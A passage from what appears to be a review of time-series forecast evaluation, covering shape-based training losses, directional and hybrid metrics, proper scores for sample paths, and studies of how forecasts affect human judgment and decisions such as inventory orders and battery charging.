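They tested DILATE on three kinds of data. The first was a set of artificial series with a sudden step, whose timing the network could predict only to within three periods. The second was a set of heartbeats, for which the network received the first 84 readings and predicted the last 56. The third was hourly road traffic, forecast a day ahead. The table gives the results for a recurrent network, which processes a series one value at a time. Each cell shows the average error over ten runs, first after training on MSE and then after training on DILATE.

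| Data | MSE (×100) | DTW (×100) | Timing error (×10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial steps | 1.10 → 1.21 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 17.2 → 14.8 |
| Heartbeats | 21.2 → 30.3 | 17.8 → 16.1 | 8.3 → 6.6 |
| Road traffic | 0.89 → 1.00 | 24.6 → 23.0 | 15.4 → 14.4 |

DILATE improved shape and timing on all three datasets, but it raised the squared error on heartbeats by 43%. With a simpler network, it tripled the squared error on road traffic while lowering the DTW distance by only 6% and barely changing the timing. On heartbeats, training the recurrent network on soft-DTW alone gave three and a half times the squared error of MSE training and more than three times the timing error.

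As expected, each loss did best on roughly what it trained the network to do, so Le Guen and Thome also used two outside measures, one for steep rises and falls and one for the timing of sudden changes. DILATE had better averages than MSE training on both, but the gains were small outside the artificial data. On heartbeats, for example, the score for steep changes improved only from 4.84 to 4.80. These experiments show that a network can learn to produce sharper forecasts, with some increase in squared error, but they do not show that anyone would make better decisions with them.

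### Newer training losses

The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) lists several later variants of DILATE, including one that limits the length of the DTW path to prevent spurious matches. Other papers don't use DTW. For example, *Towards Measuring and Modeling Geometric Structures in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) draws on a measure of image similarity.

*Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting* (Kudrat, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares short stretches of the forecast and the outcome, called patches. The method finds the strongest cycle in the outcomes and makes each patch half a cycle long, up to a maximum. Within each patch, the loss measures the correlation between the two series and compares their averages and how their values spread around those averages. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and MSE. Unlike DTW, this loss does not allow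 shifts in time.

They trained five existing models with and without the extra loss, on seven datasets and at four horizons. They judged the results by MSE and MAE, not by shape, and reported an improvement in 134 of 140 cases. For DLinear, a simple linear model, the average MSE fell by 5.2% and the MAE by 4.4%.

Training on shape can reduce the squared error more than training on the squared error itself, because MSE training is sure to find the conditional mean only with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. With limited data, an extra term can make a model less likely to fit patterns that exist only in the training data. The researchers also tuned two settings of the new loss, which gave it an advantage over plain MSE training. On one dataset, at a horizon of 720 hours, the full loss reduced DLinear's MSE from 0.504 to 0.463, but the same loss without patches raised it to 0.522.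 On exchange rates, where there is little shape to learn, one of the five models had a slightly higher average MSE with the new loss.

*STaT* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, combines similar loss terms with a different kind of input. It turns the past data into a string of letters, each standing for a line segment of a certain length and slope, and feeds a network this string, the numbers and a short text description. The training loss adds four terms to MSE, including the correlation, spread and average within patches. Cheng, Guo and colleagues compared the model with nine others on eight datasets and reported DTW and timing error as well as MSE and MAE. The table shows some of the results for daily exchange rates.

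| Model | MSE | DTW | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaT | 0.357 | 6.39 | 0.191 |
| Time-LLM | 0.392 | 8.52 | 0.242 |
| TimeCMA | 0.480 | 6.98 | 0.249 |
| FEDformer | 1.016 | 14.93 | 0.167 |

STaT has the lowest MSE and DTW distance of all ten models. FEDformer has the lowest timing error but the highest MSE and DTW distance, and the same is true on the weather data. A low timing error therefore means little unless the shape is also right. In a separate test, removing the four extra loss terms raised STaT's DTW distance by 9%, so the loss seems to affect shape.

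However, the nine competitors don't include a naive forecast, which is hard to beat on exchange rates because they are often close to a random walk. These results therefore can't show whether STaT found any real shape in the exchange rates.

### Getting the direction right

Egrioglu and Fildes re-ranked the M4 entries by directional accuracy, the share of rises and falls predicted correctly. This measure matters to a trader who only has to decide whether to buy or sell. *On the use of mean square error and directional forecast accuracy* (2026) is a simulation study of the two measures in its title as ways to choose between models.

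Directional accuracy and MSE can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a price rises by 1 on each of three days and falls by 10 on the fourth. A model that always predicts a rise of 1 gets the direction right 75% of the time and has an MSE of 30.25. A model that predicts falls of 1, 1, 1 and 10 gets the direction right only 25% of the time but has an MSE of 3. The second model would suit somebody who needs to avoid large losses.

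Directional accuracy ignores the size of the predicted change. If changes are normally distributed with mean zero and a share p of their variance is predictable, the conditional mean gets the direction right with probability

```
½ + arcsin(√p) / π
```

The forecast gets the direction right 57% of the time when p is 5%, and 65% of the time when p is 20%. In the second case, a forecaster who exaggerates the signal until the forecasts vary as much as the series still gets 65% of directions right, but has an expected squared error 38% higher. An analyst who chose models by direction alone could not tell the exaggerated forecast from the original.

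An analyst more interested in shape could compare each forecast with the previous forecast instead of the previous outcome. A flat line then gets no directions right, because it never moves. But if the forecaster adds random rises and falls of a thousandth of a unit, which can be too small to see on a chart, about half of the directions will be right and the errors will barely change.

### A hybrid of error and correlation

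Zatri, Rziki and Zine-Dine (2026), in *A Hybrid Evaluation Metric for Time Series Forecasting*, combine the size of the errors with the correlation between forecast and outcome:

```
HEM = α × RMSE / σ + (1 − α) × (1 − ρ)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, ρ is the correlation, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses to set how much the size of the errors counts. A perfect forecast scores 0.

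They tested five models on household electricity, Netflix's share price and air temperature, repeatedly forecasting one day ahead, or five trading days ahead for the shares. At α = 0.5, a different model ranked first on each dataset, but none was significantly better than the runner-up. For electricity, SARIMA, a statistical model, had the highest correlation and ranked first when α was 0.1 or less. XGBoost, a machine-learning model, had smaller errors and ranked first at every higher value they tried.

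On the Netflix data, correlation alone selected a poor model. TimesNet had the highest correlation, at only 0.10, but also the largest errors of the five models, with an RMSE 70% above the lowest. Zatri and colleagues also tested the score on perfect forecasts that they had deliberately distorted. The score rose when they added noise, smoothed the forecast or shifted it in time, and was worst when they turned it upside down. These checks confirm that the formula works as intended, but not that users would prefer the forecasts it selects.

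The formula is undefined for a perfectly flat forecast, because the correlation of a flat line with any series is 0/0. If the analyst counts that correlation as zero, a flat line at the average of the outcomes scores exactly 1 for every α. In the six-week example, the late peak scores 1.37 at α = 0.5, so the hybrid metric penalises it more than this flat line. DTW and the hybrid metric are both meant to measure shape, but their results for the late peak conflict.

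The correlation term does not reward peaks of a realistic height either. Halving every rise and fall in a forecast leaves the correlation unchanged, so for a given pattern, the best size for its movements is still the one that minimises the RMSE. Where the signal is weak, the metric therefore favours a forecast that moves much less than the series.

### What is the forecaster supposed to report?

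The main objection to these measures is that, with most of them, it is unclear what a forecaster should report. Gneiting called for a score that matches a stated feature of the predictive distribution, such as its mean. Nobody has shown in general which feature DTW or DILATE matches, so a forecaster may score best by reporting something other than what they actually expect.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a peak of 30 will come in one of weeks 2 to 5, but has no idea which. Under DTW, a forecast with the peak in any of these weeks will get a perfect score. A forecaster who knows the exact week gets the same score, so the score does not distinguish knowledge from a guess. The guess also gives the reader a definite date that the forecaster does not believe in.

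If some users do not need the exact week, as supporters could argue, it is better to ask for what they do need. A network operator could ask for the highest demand between six and nine in the evening, or for the probability that it will exceed a limit. The forecaster can answer with a mean or a probability, and squared error rewards reporting the value they actually believe. This allows for uncertain timing without rearranging the forecast afterwards.

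### Scoring many paths together

When users have many questions about the future, the forecaster can instead submit a large set of sample paths. A score for such a set is proper if forecasters can't expect to improve it by submitting paths that don't reflect their beliefs.

The usual score for one period is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Write y for the outcome, and X and X′ for two independent random draws from the forecast:

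```
CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|
```

The first part of CRPS penalises draws that are far from the outcome. The second part gives credit for spread, so an uncertain forecaster has no reason to understate the uncertainty. With a point forecast, every draw is the same, so CRPS becomes the absolute error.

CRPS is proper for each period, but it can't detect a wrong relationship between periods. In an earlier example, a shop will sell 36 units in one of the next three weeks, when its supplier runs a promotion, and 26 in each of the other two. A correct forecast consists of three equally likely paths: (36, 26, 26), (26, 36, 26) and (26, 26, 36). Swapping values between paths, while keeping each value in its own week, can produce (36, 36, 36) once and (26, 26, 26) twice. Each week still has a one-third chance of 36, so every weekly CRPS stays the same, but the new forecast implies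 a promotion in all three weeks or in none, which are both impossible.

The energy score avoids this by treating each path as a single point with as many coordinates as there are periods. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS formula with straight-line distances:

```
energy score = average ‖X − y‖ − ½ × average ‖X − X′‖
```

where ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all periods. It responds to errors in the level, the spread and the relationship between periods.

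The variogram score looks only at differences between periods. For every pair of periods i and j, it compares the real difference with the average difference in the sample paths:

```
variogram score = Σ ( |y(i) − y(j)|^p − average |X(i) − X(j)|^p )²
```

The power p is often 0.5, which reduces the influence of very large differences. The table shows all three scores for the promotion example, and lower is better for each. The CRPS is an average over the three weeks.

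| Forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One promotion, week unknown (correct) | 2.22 | 4.71 | 6.67 |
| A one-third chance each week, independently | 2.22 | 5.30 | 8.15 |
| A promotion in all three weeks or in none | 2.22 | 7.53 | 20.0 |
| Flat at 26 | 3.33 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| One path, promotion in a random week (expected) | 4.44 | 9.43 | 13.3 |

CRPS can't distinguish between the first three forecasts, but the energy score and the variogram score both rank the correct one first, whichever week the promotion falls in. Wrongly treating the weeks as independent raises the energy score by 12% and the variogram score by 22%.

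The energy score can be much less sensitive than this. Suppose sales in two weeks are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, and a forecaster gets everything right except for assuming that the two weeks are independent. The expected energy score rises by only 3%, while the expected variogram score more than doubles. With few forecasts to average, chance could easily hide a 3% difference. Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu warned in 2013 that the energy score has a limited ability to detect wrong dependence.

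The variogram score also misses some errors. Adding 100 units to every value in every path does not change it, and neither does replacing a promotion that adds 10 units with a strike that removes 10. An analyst should therefore use it together with CRPS or the energy score, which detect these errors.

Neither score gives a single path extra credit for a peak that is only slightly late, but a forecaster can earn that credit by issuing several paths that reflect uncertainty about the timing. In the six-week example, suppose the forecaster puts the peak in week 3 in 60% of the paths, and in weeks 2 and 4 in 20% each. The energy score is then 3.4 if the peak comes in week 3, and 14.7 if it comes a week earlier or later. A flat forecast at 10 scores 20 in every case, and a single path with its peak in the wrong week scores 28.3.

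## Studies of use: decisions and the people who read forecasts

Most people who rely on forecasts see a line on a chart, never an energy score or a set of sample paths. They decide whether to believe the line, then order stock, charge a battery or buy shares. Psychologists have studied how people draw such lines, and a smaller group of researchers has studied whether more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions.

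### People draw forecasts that look like the data

In the 1990s, the psychologist Nigel Harvey found that people who forecast by eye add their own variation, and add more when the past data are noisier, as Theocharis and Harvey (2015) recount in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*. In experiments Harvey published with Ewart and West in 1997, people forecast from smooth waves, some with an upward trend, with added noise ranging from none to a lot. The best forecast would have continued the wave without the noise.

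In *Bars, lines and points*, Reimers and Harvey (2022) tested the effect on a much larger scale. Each participant saw 50 past sales figures that followed a trend, and clicked on the chart to forecast the next eight. On a chart 700 pixels high, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 pixels for some people and 10 for others. Reimers and Harvey then fitted a smooth curve to each person's eight forecasts and measured how far the forecasts scattered around it, so someone who drew a smooth line would have had no scatter even if they misjudged the trend.

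Among the 856 people left after Reimers and Harvey removed outliers, noise in the data accounted for 37% of the variation in the scatter of their forecasts, setting aside the effects of the other conditions. In a second experiment, with 783 people and downward trends, the figure was 31%. These are large effects, and participants had a reason to avoid adding noise, since the 50 people whose forecasts were closest to the noiseless trend received bonuses. But the participants came from an internet rewards scheme and spent about two minutes on the task, so professional forecasters may behave differently.

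People also add movement when the best forecast is a flat line. Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2018) showed 60 students the yearly number of hurricanes on the Atlantic coast of the United States, a series with no significant trend or dependence between years. Each student saw 30 years of data and forecast the next five, then repeated the task 12 times, with the data moving forward a year each time. Forecasts that stayed at the mean would have had the lowest expected error, but the students' forecasts rose or fell by an average of 1.9 hurricanes from one forecast year to the next.

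Researchers disagree about why people add variation to their forecasts. Theochari (2013), in *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience*, describes two explanations. One is that people judge a forecast by how closely it resembles the data, and the other is that they see patterns in random noise and try to continue them. Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do People Predict a Random Walk?*, offer a third. They found that people's forecasts of random walks were too volatile, and compared several models of how the mind might produce them. In the models that fitted best, people mentally sample possible outcomes, and this sampling produces the variation even if they aren't trying to make the forecast look realistic.

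Harvey's main finding fits all three explanations. Someone who imagines one possible value for each period and reports it will produce a sample path, which scatters more when the series is noisier. The experiments therefore show clearly that people add noise, but are weaker evidence that people want a forecast to resemble its series. A person might draw a jagged line by hand and still trust a flat one from a computer.

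Theocharis and Harvey thought that people use each forecast as the starting point for the next, so that random errors build up along the path. They asked some students to forecast the most distant of five periods first and then fill in the rest. This made the forecasts more accurate, especially for the later periods, and brought their path closer to the best possible path.

### Accounts from practice

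Evidence about how people react to flat forecasts made by software is mostly anecdotal. In *All Hail the Flatline Forecast!*, a column in Foresight, Kolassa (2023) remarks that people are much more relaxed about a forecast that wiggles at the start, even if it then goes flat. That fits Hyndman's story of the consultant who added random noise to please clients. *Human judgment*, a chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, explains that managers find a straight line strange next to variable demand and add movement to it.

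In 2019 SAS, which sells forecasting software, published an anecdote about senior managers who rejected a flat forecast for a product. A program had produced it with simple exponential smoothing. An analyst then built a seasonal model that included October and November promotions, which the company had run in 2015 and 2017, skipped in 2016, and planned again for 2018. The new model's MAE was 46,926 units, 47% below the flat forecast's 87,814. It is unclear from the blog post whether these errors come from held-out data, so the improvement in real forecasts may have been smaller. Still, the managers were right that the flat forecast had missed something, since the model estimated that each promotion added more than 170,000 units.

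A manager who dislikes flat lines would welcome either Kolassa's wiggle, which adds no information, or the SAS analyst's seasonal model, which did add some. The dislike alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast needs changing. Some of the distrust may also have little to do with shape. *Human judgment* reports that people in experiments tended to discount a forecast more if they thought it came from a statistical model than from a person. They were more willing to accept software's forecast if they could choose the model from several. Offering that choice might win users' trust without adding noise to the forecast.

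In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain and found that staff had adjusted the software's figure in 75% of cases. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because people made them only when they had reliable news, such as a coming promotion. Small adjustments made little difference and sometimes reduced accuracy. In review meetings, managers could find a reason for every movement in past sales, including random ones.

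Some of the small changes may have been attempts to make a flat line look more natural, but Fildes and Goodwin did not record the shape of the forecasts before and after adjustment. They looked for evidence that adjustments in the wrong direction came from misjudging when a promotion would take effect, but found none. Excessive optimism was a more likely cause.

### When a larger error leads to a better decision

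Fildes and Goodwin found that staff at one of the four companies, a retailer, were estimating how much stock the shops needed, a level that demand would rarely exceed. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550. When they raised a forecast, the MAPE rose from 32% to 65% on average. This made them look like terrible forecasters of demand, although the higher figures could have been sensible orders.

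Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 40, and each unit of unmet demand costs the retailer nine times as much as each unsold unit. The order with the lowest expected cost is the 90th percentile of demand, 551 units.

| Number of units ordered | Expected absolute error, as a forecast | Expected cost, in units of one unsold item |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32 | 160 |
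| 551 | 55 | 70 |

The higher figure has a 72% larger error but less than half the cost. Fildes and Goodwin still criticised the retailer, because nobody had worked out how often the shops should run out of stock, and other managers could mistake the adjusted figures for expected demand. They recommended forecasting the most likely demand first, then accounting separately for the costs of ordering too much or too little.

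Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute (2025), in *Integrating Forecasting and Inventory Decisions Using Machine Learning*, studied whether companies could skip the forecast. At three large Belgian food companies, they compared the usual two-step method, forecasting demand and then calculating an order, with a model that predicts the best order quantity directly. The direct method brought substantial savings for products with smoother sales. The two-step method did better for products with erratic or lumpy sales, where quantities varied widely and often fell to zero.

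The editor of Foresight, previewing the article, summarised its result as that better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better inventory decisions. A company should therefore compare the costs of its orders as well as the errors of its forecasts. The study is weaker evidence about shape because it compared two ways of choosing an order, and either could start from flat or variable forecasts. It also covered only three companies in one industry.

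*Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) explains the trade-off between the two methods. When forecasting and ordering are separate steps, a company can replace its forecasting model without rebuilding its ordering system, but the model with the lowest error may not produce the cheapest orders. Training a model directly on costs fixes this, but it is harder to do, may need a specially designed model, and typically gives no predictive distribution for use in other decisions.

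### Accuracy and investment returns

Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke report in the Journal of Forecasting that accuracy measures based on MSE often correlate weakly or even negatively with the economic value of return forecasts to investors. They measure value by the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. They derive an error measure that takes risk into account and show that RMSE is a special case of it under restrictive assumptions. Using several portfolio strategies, they examine how much each assumption weakens the link between error and performance, both in a simulation with normal, independent returns and on real data.

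A simple case shows how the link can break. Suppose two shares have equally variable returns with a correlation of 0.9, and an investor chooses a portfolio by weighing its expected return against its variance. Errors in the forecasts of the two expected returns, e₁ and e₂, then reduce the investor's expected benefit in proportion to

```
(e₁ + e₂)² / (2 × 1.9)  +  (e₁ − e₂)² / (2 × 0.1)
```

If both forecasts are too high by 2 points, the loss is 4.2. If one is too high by 1 point and the other too low by 1, the loss is 20, although the squared error is a quarter as large. The second pair of forecasts makes one of two highly correlated shares look better than the other, so the investor buys a lot of it and bets against the other. If the shares were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the loss would be proportional to the squared error, and MSE would rank the forecasts correctly.

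Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke had found such extreme portfolios in an earlier working paper, *Lost in Translation* (2024). When returns were more predictable, the portfolios earned more on average, but the predictions also varied more, which led to extreme holdings and poor risk-adjusted performance. In simpler market-timing strategies, however, greater predictability substantially improved Sharpe ratios. The same forecasts can therefore help or harm an investor, depending on the decision rule.

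These findings concern errors across different assets at the same time, and don't show whether a forecast has peaks in the right places. There are also few inventory and investment studies, and their results depend on the costs and decision rules in each setting. To test shape directly, researchers would give planners forecasts with the same average error but different paths, then compare the results of their decisions. Without such tests, worked examples are the clearest way to separate the effect of shape from other effects.

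### Charging a battery before the evening peak

Suppose a home uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity every hour except from 6 to 7 in the evening, when it uses 5. The owner has an empty battery that holds 4 kWh and charges at 1 kWh an hour, and wants to keep the home's highest hourly draw from the grid as low as possible. The owner plans to start charging four hours before the forecast peak, but won't charge the battery if the forecast is flat.

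The result depends on how the battery is controlled. A responsive battery stops charging and supplies the home as soon as demand rises, while one on a fixed timetable charges and discharges at the planned times whatever happens.

| Forecast | Total absolute error (kWh) | Highest hourly draw, responsive battery (kWh) | Highest hourly draw, fixed timetable (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at the right time | 0 | 2 | 2 |
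| Peak one hour early | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Peak one hour late | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Peak three hours late | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Flat at 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With a responsive battery, a forecast an hour late works as well as a perfect one. The battery has stored 3 kWh by 6 o'clock, enough to cut the draw at the peak from 5 kWh to 2. Even a forecast three hours late cuts it to 4. The flat forecast doesn't reduce the draw at all, but it scores better on MAE and MASE than any of the mistimed peaks.

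If the battery follows a fixed timetable, however, the late forecast is worse than the flat one, because the battery is still charging when the actual peak arrives. The double penalty then reflects a real disadvantage for the user. A forecaster who wants credit for a nearly correct peak needs to know whether the user can react when the peak comes.

An owner with a responsive battery could also ignore the forecast and charge early every afternoon, which would work just as well in this example. The timing matters more if keeping the battery full has a drawback, such as faster ageing. Even then, the owner needs only the earliest time the peak might begin, not an hourly forecast. If the peak is equally likely to start at 5, 6 or 7, having the battery full by 5 covers every case.

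### Ordering stock for a month

Suppose a shop sells 20, 20, 60 and 20 units over four weeks. If it receives all its stock at the start of the month and can store it, only the total matters. The table also shows what happens if the shop instead arranges four weekly deliveries in advance, each equal to that week's forecast, and keeps unsold units for later weeks.

| Forecast | Total absolute error | Units short, one monthly delivery | Units short, weekly deliveries |
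|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 18, 18, 54, 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20, 60, 20, 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 60 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

A flat forecast of 30 gives exactly the right monthly delivery, and so do both forecasts that put the peak in the wrong week. The forecast with the right pattern has by far the smallest weekly errors, but it is 10% too low every week, so it leaves the shop 12 units short. A flat forecast of 20 would also score better on MASE than one of 30, although it leaves the shop short of stock, as the zero forecast does for intermittent sales.

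A real shop would order more than the expected total to allow for uncertainty, but the weekly pattern still wouldn't affect the size of a monthly order. The pattern matters when deliveries are weekly. A forecast peak that comes a week late leaves the shop 40 units short, four times the shortage from the flat forecast of 30. A peak that comes a week early causes no shortage, because the shop can store the extra 40 units until customers want them, although a product like fresh bread would go to waste.
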